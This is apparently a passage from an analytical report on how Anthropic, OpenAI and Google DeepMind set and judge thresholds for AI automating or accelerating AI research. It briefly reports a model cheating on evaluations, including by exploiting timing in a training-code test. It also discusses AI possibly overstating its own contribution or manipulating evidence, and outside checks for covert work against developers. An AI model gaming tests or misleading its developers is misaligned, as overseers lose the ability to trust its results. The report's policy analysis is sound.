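Anthropic acknowledged much of this. On 10 February, it wrote that ruling out the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In the system card, it called the case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was highly probable that models could cross it in the near future. It also prepared the sabotage risk report that a crossing would have required, so a wrong judgement would have mattered less.

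The better evidence for Opus 4.6 came from how Anthropic's staff used it. The model failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff complained that it struggled to revise a plan when new information arrived and lacked taste in finding simple solutions. Concrete failures are much harder to explain away than an opinion poll, and they bear directly on whether a model can "fully" automate a job. METR saw some examples privately and counted them as meaningful evidence.

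METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the published report alone. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a dangerous field. Soon after the release, thezvi took a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5.

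One of METR's objections became more important with the next model. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress might be dramatically faster even though AI could not fully replace any researcher. Even if all staff said that the model couldn't replace a junior colleague, that would not rule out such a speedup.

### Mythos Preview and the steeper trend

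By April 2026 the task suites were of almost no further use in judging whether a model had crossed the threshold. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview system card, the model completed two of the three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, mentions two new kinds of cheating during the evaluations, one of which exploited the timing in the test of training code.

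In a survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's threshold had by then risen to replacing its entire research staff, which a model can't do if it can't replace the most junior researchers. The result was therefore stronger evidence that the model hadn't crossed the threshold than it would have been in February. The survey will stop being useful once most people answer yes, because a model that can replace entry-level researchers may not be able to replace senior ones.

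Anthropic said its main reason for ruling out substitution was that it had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. In the system card, Anthropic supported this with examples of the model's shortcomings compared with those employees. METR and Epoch AI also tested the model before release. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

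The acceleration condition was harder to rule out. Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, and Mythos Preview scored well above the old trend. *Section 2*, a companion page to the online summary, reports that the trend line became between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep, depending on the date chosen for the bend. Nearly all of that range is above two, which would mean that scores were rising more than twice as fast as before.

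There are good reasons to distrust the exact ratio. Most of the benchmarks behind the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depended on the few that were still difficult. A single very capable model at the end of a trend line can also make the whole line look steeper. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, scored only about one point above the old trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year.

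But Anthropic did not rest its decision on these doubts. It accepted that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend and argued that AI had not caused them. The companion page lists four reasons, which are not equally strong:

- Anthropic said it could confidently trace the gains to advances made by human researchers. This would be decisive if true, but it depends on internal records and on a judgement about who deserves the credit for work that people and Claude did together.
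- Several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research advance did not survive investigation. This shows that Anthropic was checking, although an accumulation of small improvements could speed up research without any famous success.
- A model's score reflects the research that went into building it. Mythos Preview could not have contributed to work that was finished before it existed. So the steeper line could not show what Mythos Preview would do to research, and for the same reason it offered no reassurance about the next model.
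- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic pointed out that progress would not speed up by the same factor.

The last point is correct, but how much it helps depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Under Chan and colleagues' equations, quadrupling research labour would make algorithms improve two to seven times as fast, depending on how well extra researchers can work in parallel. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast.

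It isn't clear what the fourfold figure means either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it straightforwardly, as meaning that Anthropic would be indifferent between having the model and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. That would be an enormous gain, and in the rest of the title the writer says it would lead them to "radically shorten" their estimate of the time until more powerful AI arrives. Redwood Research also asks whether Anthropic as an institution believes the number or was only passing on what its staff had said.

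Anthropic's rule for its first survey, in November 2025, was that a median productivity boost of threefold or more would prevent it from ruling out the entry-level threshold. If the fourfold estimate is comparable, Mythos Preview would have failed that test five months later. Anthropic had warned that the rule was new and likely to change, and the threshold it belonged to no longer existed. Still, a company that exceeds its own limit on productivity gains should explain why the limit was wrong.

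Events since April have weakened the argument that human researchers were responsible for the acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that Mythos Preview was not an isolated result. By August, Anthropic regarded its models as a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Human advances may well have started the acceleration, as the company said, with AI then becoming increasingly important in keeping it going.

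### The models of summer and autumn 2026

The later determinations lean more on comparison with earlier models and with the trend.

| Model | Date | Main reasons for judging that it had not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No advance on Anthropic's most capable model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Well below Anthropic's engineers and on the expected trend |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Research ability comparable to Mythos 5, and not close to replacing research staff |
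| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Well below Anthropic's researchers |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | No sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Not close to replacing research staff at a competitive cost, with some uncertainty |

Comparing a new model with one Anthropic has already examined saves a lot of work. If the new model is no better, it is unlikely to be able to replace researchers whom the earlier model could not. Anthropic could therefore assess Opus 4.8 fairly quickly, and it relied partly on the same reasoning for Opus 5. However, any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the models compared with it. Comparison also works much better for judging substitution than acceleration, because a model that is only as good as its predecessor can still speed up research if the company runs more copies of it or organises its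 work around them.

The trend is less reassuring. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5's abilities were "on the expected trendline of improvement", and METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's overall conclusion. But METR's estimate implies that Anthropic's scores had already been rising unusually quickly for eight months. If the expected trendline includes those months, a model can be on it even when progress is almost twice as fast as in early 2025.

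METR also tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic again reported that the findings were consistent with its own assessment. These pre-release tests were a real check on what the models could do, but a short test of one model can't measure how quickly a company's research is moving. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR later thought plausible, it was wrong about the acceleration condition when it cleared Opus 5 later that month, even if it was right that the model could not replace its staff.

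### A quarter of the work without a doubling of the pace

In September 2026 Anthropic published two findings that seem to conflict. Its R&D Automation Index showed that the share of the company's AI research work that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Five days later, Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

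Both can be true because the index measures who does the work, while the system card describes how quickly the models improve. If Claude had removed all human effort from the 26% and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast by the bottleneck calculation. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with much of the other work, or smaller, since people still supervise and correct the tasks that Claude leads. Either way, it could still be far below the tripling of algorithmic progress in Anthropic's example.

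Researchers also developed Opus 5.5 over the preceding months, when Claude led a much smaller share. If the share rose steadily from near zero in February, it averaged about 13% over those months. Any acceleration from the August level of automation would mostly appear in later models.

The index is mainly relevant to the substitution condition. It shows that Anthropic was still some way from meeting that condition, because a person supervised even the quarter of the work that Claude led. The condition also limits cost, but the index contains no information about cost.

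The finding about Opus 5.5 concerns the acceleration condition. The index is relevant there too, but only to the question of causes. When Claude led less than 1% of the work, Anthropic could plausibly credit a burst of progress to its human researchers. Doing so is much harder when Claude leads a quarter of the work, and Anthropic requires only a "plausible" case that automation accounts for a substantial part of a doubling.

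The rise from less than 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much changed. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least "collaborates", the step below "leads" on the scale. If many tasks were already near the top of "collaborates" in February, a modest improvement would have moved many of them to "leads" at once. Slower improvement in the months before would have left the index almost unchanged.

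Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Claude may overstate its own contribution, or misjudge how much guidance a person gave outside the records it can see. A consistent bias would distort the level more than the trend, provided the same model rated both months by the same rules. It is still an awkward way to measure a threshold that exists partly because AI might mislead its developer. Anthropic's recommendations for that threshold urge developers to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

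The company had faced a milder form of this problem with Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk, because it had found no sign of coherent hidden goals in the model. But it warned that teams in a hurry might accept changes to the tests that they did not fully understand. People could check the index with little effort by rating a random sample of the same work, but even an accurate index wouldn't show whether the research was good.

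### An outside test of whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not simply have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected both.

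The agents could do the technical work, but experts in the subject did not think they had produced acceptable research. Anthropic's staff had described the same division in February. It also limits what Mythos Preview's four insights out of five show about its research ability, because the evaluators in that test already knew which insights mattered. A researcher with an open question has no list to check against, and has to decide which results are worth pursuing and when the evidence is strong enough to support a claim.

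Two projects are too few to support a percentage, and Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's most capable model. The original authors may also have been hard to satisfy because they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. The failure was probably not limited to Claude, though, because a run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

The study is good evidence that AI in mid-2026 could not replace research staff, and it supports Anthropic's judgement about substitution more convincingly than another staff survey would. It is much less relevant to acceleration. A company might still make much faster progress if agents can do all the engineering while people choose the questions and reject the bad answers. METR had raised this possibility about Opus 4.6.

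### The crossing that no model triggered

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, a day after it had cleared Mythos 5.2. The two judgements are compatible because the disclosure concerned the company's overall progress and its future models. But it would have badly surprised a reader who had relied on the system cards, since the Opus 5.5 card had given the opposite answer about acceleration only seven weeks earlier.

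The system cards were a poor place to look for signs of acceleration. Anthropic writes one when it releases a model, and the tests and surveys mostly concern what that model can do. Acceleration can begin between releases, or through better use of a model already judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic could have given much better warning if, each time it judged a model, it had also published its estimate of the chance that the next one would cross the threshold.

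## OpenAI's self-improvement category

When Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold in February 2026, OpenAI still had a roughly similar one. OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI research. The lower level, High, describes AI that works as a good assistant to every researcher. The upper level, Critical, describes AI that does the research itself or makes it several times faster. Reaching High would add very little to OpenAI's existing obligations, and the framework doesn't specify which safeguards Critical requires.

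### From model autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had no separate category for AI research. It covered the subject under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and escape from the company's computers.

In that version (OpenAI, 2023), a model reached High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a real company codebase and so take a significant step towards self-improvement. It reached Critical if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, copy itself out past the company's security measures, or "conduct AI research fully autonomously". OpenAI's example of such research was finding and validating, without help, a way to get the same result with half the computing power. OpenAI warned that a model with this ability could set off an intelligence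 explosion.

The example is unusually concrete. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a twofold gain equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. But OpenAI didn't specify how large the training run had to be, and gains are often much easier to find in small runs. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, sped up small-scale training code 52-fold but was not a replacement for Anthropic's researchers.

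OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split model autonomy into three capabilities. AI self-improvement became a "tracked category" with its own thresholds, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Autonomous replication became a "research category", meaning that OpenAI studies the danger but has not yet set thresholds for it. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, also became a research category. Anthropic had also demoted autonomous replication six months earlier.

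OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI singled out self-improvement because it could bring "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". That reason is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the danger be measurable. OpenAI can partly avoid this problem by testing what a model can do instead of how fast the company is progressing, but its definitions depend on both.

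### The two levels

A model reaches the High threshold when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

Critical means that the model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough to reach this level. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks instead of the 20 it would take at the 2024 pace.

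| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| High: ability | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase | Has the impact of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
| High: consequence | Tighter security, and no release until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| Critical: ability | Replicates, escapes, or does AI research fully autonomously | Outperforms human research scientists, or causes progress at five times the 2024 pace |
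| Critical: consequence | No further development until safeguards reduce the risk to High | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |

The leading indicator resembles the substitution condition but requires more skill. Karnofsky's tripwire requires AI only to match a leading research team, while OpenAI's indicator requires AI to be better than people. OpenAI is less strict about the AI's cost and sets no limit on it. The lagging indicator is an acceleration condition with a factor of five, compared with Anthropic's factor of two.

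Both levels use 2024 as a baseline, so OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does not need to estimate how fast it would be moving today without AI. But that baseline becomes a less useful comparison each year. If OpenAI has many more chips and researchers than it had in 2024, some of any speed-up will come from them, and someone must still decide how much the model caused.

### What follows from High

If a model reaches High for biological weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines for High list only security controls. OpenAI also has a general rule that any High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, but it doesn't specify those safeguards for a model that is good at research.

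The emphasis on security is partly sensible, since a good research assistant poses little danger when a customer uses it but might pose more if a rival stole it. The guidelines deal much less well with a model that works against its developer from inside. OpenAI requires protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, but it ties this requirement to High capability in cybersecurity, because a model that can hack might break out of its restrictions. A misaligned model that wrote most of the company's training code could do serious damage without hacking anything.

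This gap has mattered less as models have improved at hacking. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, High for cybersecurity, which already required High-level security and the internal protections. Rating it High for self-improvement too would have added almost no requirements.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, argues that the High threshold for self-improvement is "not too high" because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. That seems right. High is a reasonable place for an early warning, which is how OpenAI describes it. By the time a model reaches High, the company is supposed to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical. It hasn't published a list of those investments or said how much progress counts as significant, so outsiders couldn't tell whether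 it had met the deadline.

### What follows from Critical

At the Critical level, the main instruction is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. According to the same commentary, these did not yet exist. OpenAI would therefore be writing the standard when it had the most to lose from a strict one.

The cybersecurity category has the same instruction, and GPT-6 Astra was a test of it. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by 18 August the company had paused one kind of reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts.) OpenAI also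 stopped work on Astra that didn't meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and set out stronger safeguards. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) two days later.

OpenAI slowed down before it was certain, in line with its framework, which applies the extra precautions to models "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as to those already there. But it went from a first public warning to a finished system card in about four weeks. At the pace in the self-improvement definition, that is long enough to produce another generation of models, so safeguards developed after the warning might be out of date before anyone had tested them.

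If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that category. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" after a competitor had done so, and described safety experts as split over the new policy.

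This clause makes some sense for weapons advice, because withholding the advice achieves less if a terrorist can already get it from another company's model. It makes much less sense for self-improvement, where the danger comes from the developer's own research. A feedback loop at one company doesn't make a second loop elsewhere any safer, and it may leave both companies with less time to be careful. The condition about overall risk, if applied honestly, should rarely allow OpenAI to use the clause for self-improvement, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition is met.

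### The promised rewrite

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which date from 2023. Astra then reached Critical in cybersecurity, apparently under the old version.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by mid-November. In September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Its *Safety* page lists revised rules for model behaviour in October, but no new Preparedness Framework up to 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still divides its assessment into the same three tracked categories and refers to High and Critical. The definitions from April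 2025 therefore probably still apply.

In late November, OpenAI's leaders suggested a different approach for other companies, based on perplexity thresholds. OpenAI hasn't explained whether these would replace the self-improvement category or be used alongside it. InfoCom notes that the leaders also didn't say how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

### Whether the Critical line comes too late

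*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical threshold is triggered too late, that OpenAI certifies itself, and that nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the threshold.

At five times the 2024 pace, three months of sustained progress equal 15 months at the 2024 rate. How late the lagging indicator is met depends on how long "several months" is, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

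| Time at five times the 2024 pace | Progress at the 2024 rate | Model generations, at four weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 months | about 2 |
| 3 months | 15 months | about 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6 or 7 |

The post assumes six months of research at five times the normal pace and arrives at roughly three years of progress. The exact figure is two and a half years, but the assumption is generous to OpenAI because it has the pace jump to five times normal overnight. If the pace instead climbed steadily to that level over six months and stayed there for another six, the climb would add 18 months of progress, for a total of four years' worth in one year.

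A factor of five is also very high. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress. If chips keep contributing at the old rate, algorithms must improve nine times as fast as normal for overall progress to be five times as fast. Under Chan and colleagues' equations, that takes between five and 81 times as much research labour, depending on how well extra researchers can work in parallel. A company that progressed at four times the 2024 pace every year would never meet the lagging indicator.

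The complaint about lateness is right about the lagging indicator but too harsh on the framework as a whole. A superhuman research agent would cross the line without months of waiting, and OpenAI must also add precautions when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. The Astra episode suggests that the company takes forecasts seriously, at least in cybersecurity. How well these two provisions answer the complaint depends on whether OpenAI can recognise a superhuman researcher when it has one, or predict that one is coming.

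### Measuring it, and who measures

The framework has no test for a superhuman research scientist and no way to decide when two improvements are equivalent. It defines a model generation only by the example of o1 and o3. The LessWrong post supports its complaint with an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly algorithms for the initial stage of training improve. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the fastest plausible rate is about three times the slowest, even though researchers have studied this trend for years. Much recent progress comes from later stages of training, where it is harder to measure. The author suspects that a fivefold acceleration could already be hidden in the uncertainty.

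That probably goes too far, because a company would surely notice a fivefold speed-up that produced a new generation every four weeks. Speed-ups of two or three times are harder to measure over a few months, since one unusually good model can change the result. The complaints about lateness and measurement therefore conflict. Lowering the factor from five to two, the figure the post mentions for Anthropic, would give an earlier warning but make it much harder to know whether the pace of progress had doubled.

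OpenAI's staff run automated tests before a release and may add "deep dives", which can include work by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirms that company leaders make the final decisions. A committee of the board oversees them.

The 2023 version promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations, though at intervals the advisory group or company leaders could choose. Under the 2025 version, outsiders test a model's abilities if OpenAI decides a release warrants it and suitable testing is feasible. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. Outside groups had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities.

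Part of the explanation may be that research is harder to inspect from outside. A biologist can judge a model's answers about viruses without knowing about OpenAI, but someone judging the pace of research needs the company's records and access to its staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 showed that such an outside inspection is possible.

### OpenAI's partial response

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the post directly. It has since accepted parts of the criticism without changing the threshold.

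In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and human oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. By proposing them, OpenAI in effect admitted that the existing measures are inadequate. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend the standards to license or approve models. Governments would decide whether to write them into law, and OpenAI would keep the decision it would lose under the post's proposal.

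Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks company frameworks may eventually have to become widely mandated standards, perhaps involving third-party auditors, governments or international bodies. He strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, which makes the lack of agreed measures a more urgent problem for OpenAI than for a company that doubts this will happen.

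In November, OpenAI gave four outside groups access to its internal systems, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

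The public could learn more about the danger of a misaligned research model from these assessments than from any High or Critical label. But none of the tasks involves deciding whether OpenAI's models have reached either level of self-improvement, so the complaint about self-certification still applies.

### A two-month time horizon as the line

The LessWrong post proposes that OpenAI should instead halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, reaches two months, and that an independent body should decide when this has happened. The author picks two months as the time a good researcher might need, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. The author admits the number is arbitrary and wonders whether even this is too permissive, but wants a definite commitment in advance.

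A threshold based on time horizon would be much clearer than one based on a fivefold acceleration. Evaluators can measure a time horizon before release without deciding what counts as a generation, and a company can't reinterpret the number after a model has passed it. Models would also probably reach this threshold much earlier.

A model might also reach the two-month line sooner than the author expects. The author assumes that horizons double every three and a half months and hopes for roughly two years of preparation. Two months is about 350 working hours. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 was 16 hours, which is four and a half doublings short of that, or about 16 months. On those assumptions, a model would reach the line in the second half of 2027 rather than in 2028.

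METR was already running out of suitable tasks at 16 hours. To measure a horizon of two months, it would need tasks more than 20 times as long, and enough of them to make a 50% success rate meaningful. Ideally, each task would also have a human completion time for comparison. If three people each spent two months on each of 20 tasks, the comparison alone would take ten years of skilled labour, and models might improve several times over before it was finished. Using shorter tasks and extrapolating would take less labour, but the result would then depend on a trend line, as the present threshold does.

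A time horizon also misses part of the danger. It measures whether AI can finish a well-defined task alone, so it is closer to the substitution condition. A company might speed up greatly using agents with a horizon of only two weeks if its staff are good at dividing projects into two-week tasks. The proposal would work better as an additional threshold, with the acceleration condition kept to cover that case.

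### How OpenAI has classed its models

The first models that OpenAI judged under the 2025 framework, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in any tracked category. Since then, models have advanced much faster through the cybersecurity levels than through the self-improvement levels. As of early October 2026, OpenAI was not known to have declared any model, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, even High for self-improvement.

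The structure of the GPT-6.2 card suggests that in November OpenAI was still trying to determine whether the model had reached High in self-improvement. The card lists separate groups of evaluations for High and Critical in biology, but only evaluations for High and some "additional informational assessments" in self-improvement.

Those evaluations test a model, but High is defined by the model's effect on every researcher in the company. That effect depends on how many copies people run, how good the surrounding tools are and how much time researchers spend checking the results. Two companies could use the same model, and only one of them might get the benefit of a mid-career assistant for each researcher. A test before release can't show whether a company will get that benefit, so OpenAI should also measure how its researchers' output changes after release.

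In June 2026, the outside evaluator METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR gave three values for the model's time horizon and regarded none of them as robust, so time horizon, the measure proposed in the LessWrong post, could not have settled the question by itself. METR's conclusion is still good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, but it is almost no evidence about High, because an assistant can be very useful without being able to run a research programme.

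### Whether an intern is already High

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of an "automated research intern" bears directly on whether its models have reached the High threshold. OpenAI's definition includes some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days and that few human interns could do. The system may therefore be closer to the mid-career engineer used as the benchmark for High than the word "intern" suggests.

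The agents' reliability is evidence against their having reached High. OpenAI's agents needed help in more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and a mid-career engineer who needed help that often would not be "highly performant". That figure also leaves out the time people lost on failed tasks. But an intervention might be a one-line answer to a reasonable question, and the figure covers six months, so it includes older and presumably weaker models.

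Running many agents at once can help a model reach the High threshold, because the threshold depends on total impact. Suppose a researcher's agents do the equivalent of 70 hours of engineering a week, but she discards 20 hours' worth and spends 10 hours of her own time supervising. She still gains 40 hours, as much as a full-time assistant would give her, even though each agent is much less dependable than a person.

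A full-time assistant can add at most one person's working hours to the researcher's own, so High probably means roughly doubling her output, or less. Workers elsewhere had reported gains ranging from 1.4 times in METR's survey to about 4 times at Anthropic, which suggests that leading companies were somewhere near the High threshold by the time OpenAI announced its intern. However, none of these figures comes from a controlled comparison at OpenAI.

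In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam offered a less dramatic interpretation, that models' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. If he is right, newer models were not becoming much better at the work OpenAI most wants to automate, and it would be odd to declare the High threshold reached because of them. But the models' effect on research could still grow while scores stay flat, because researchers can get more from models of the same ability by running more of them, and OpenAI had greatly increased the share of its research computing used this way.

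OpenAI's announcement of the intern doesn't establish that the company has reached High, because it describes what the best system can do, while High requires a large benefit for every researcher. But it makes High plausible enough that OpenAI should explain why it has not declared it. To test whether it has reached High, the company could withhold the newest agents from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare their output with everyone else's. This wouldn't reproduce the 2024 baseline exactly, because the teams without the newest agents would still have older tools, but a large difference would be enough to show that OpenAI had reached High. The company would lose almost nothing by declaring High too early, since High would add so little to what it must already do.

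## Google DeepMind's two research levels, and other companies' versions

Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and another for AI that can automate it, so it can recommend different security for each. Anthropic has a single threshold that either capability is enough to meet, and OpenAI puts both in its Critical level.

### The two levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. It calls its thresholds "critical capability levels," and two of them concern AI research.

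| Level | What a model must do to reach it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | It has sped up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | RAND level 3 |
| Automation level 1 | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that researches AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | RAND level 4 |

Google gives no number for "substantially", which could reasonably mean progress 1.5 times as fast as before, or twice as fast. Google also doesn't specify which years count as history, so, like Anthropic, it has to judge when AI began to contribute.

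The automation level is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean every team, including the hardest to automate, or just one small team. The first reading fits better with Google's concern that such a model could quickly lead to far more powerful ones. Google's "approximately comparable" cost limit is stricter than Anthropic's, since Anthropic allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people.

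### Why acceleration gets weaker security

Level 3 on RAND's five-level scale may include measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and better-protected data centres. Google recommends a lower level than either for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it considers models that can do AI research the most important to protect from theft.

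Google's reason is that a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. Google stops at level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models integrated into a company's workflows, not from a model alone. Someone who stole only the weights would lack the surrounding software, the staff who know how to use it and Google's chips. The theft would therefore do less damage, and Google doesn't think the risk justifies security that would substantially slow innovation.

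A model that can replace a whole team needs much less support. Anyone with enough computing power could use it to quickly reach far more dangerous abilities, so Google accepts the greater burden.

This argument is strong when applied to criminals, who have no AI laboratory in which to use the model. It is weaker for a state-backed developer that already has staff, chips and tools and lacks only a better model. A thief inside Google's network might also take the workflow software.

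Google presents both security levels as recommendations to the whole industry, and emphasises this for level 4. It may apply weaker security than it recommends if that security still matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similarly capable models. Google could therefore protect its models poorly if every other leading developer did too.

### Changes since 2024

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of the lower research level. The upper level was full automation of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

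In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) changed the example to a doubling of overall AI progress compared with 2020–2024. This bar may be about as high as the previous one, though it looks lower. In Anthropic's example, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Version 2.0 also introduced the current automation level, including its reference to comparable costs.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, removed both the number and the dates. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the lower level if it "can" accelerate AI development or had already done so. Since version 3.0, only a model that "has been used" this way counts, so the company has to wait until the acceleration has happened. Over the following months, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, adding a factor of two and allowing itself to act on an acceleration it expects.

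Version 3.1 did not change the wording of either research level. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the main changes were earlier tracking of some risks and stronger security against misuse. Google also merged its research and misalignment sections, which makes sense because a misaligned model would have some of its best opportunities while doing AI research.

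The loss of the doubling figure matters more than any of this. The word "substantially" lets Google respond to an acceleration slower than a doubling, but also explain away a faster one. An example figure would have kept most of the flexibility and given outsiders something to check.

### Google's own progress as evidence

For most dangers, Google has to assume that someone outside will try harder than its testers. A terrorist group might spend a year trying to get weapons advice out of a model that Google tested for a few weeks, so the tests have to be conservative. But Google itself is trying to get as much AI research as possible out of Gemini, and it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort. It may therefore judge the research levels partly by how much its own work has sped up.

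This rule is sensible because a company's actual research includes long, messy projects that no test reproduces. Anthropic had to rely on real use of its models and on staff surveys once Claude became too capable for its task suites to measure. Google planned to use this kind of evidence from the start.

But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that in August 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had written Gemini off and no longer counted DeepMind among the frontier laboratories. However hard Google tried, a rival with better agent software might have got more research out of Gemini, so Google's own results set only a minimum for what its models can do.

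A new model also has no record of past use. If Google finished training a model that could replace a research team, nothing in the company's earlier progress would reveal this, but a hard test might. Internal progress is therefore much better evidence for the acceleration level than for the automation level. Google allows itself to use both internal progress and test results, which is right as long as it keeps building harder tests.

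### Alert thresholds

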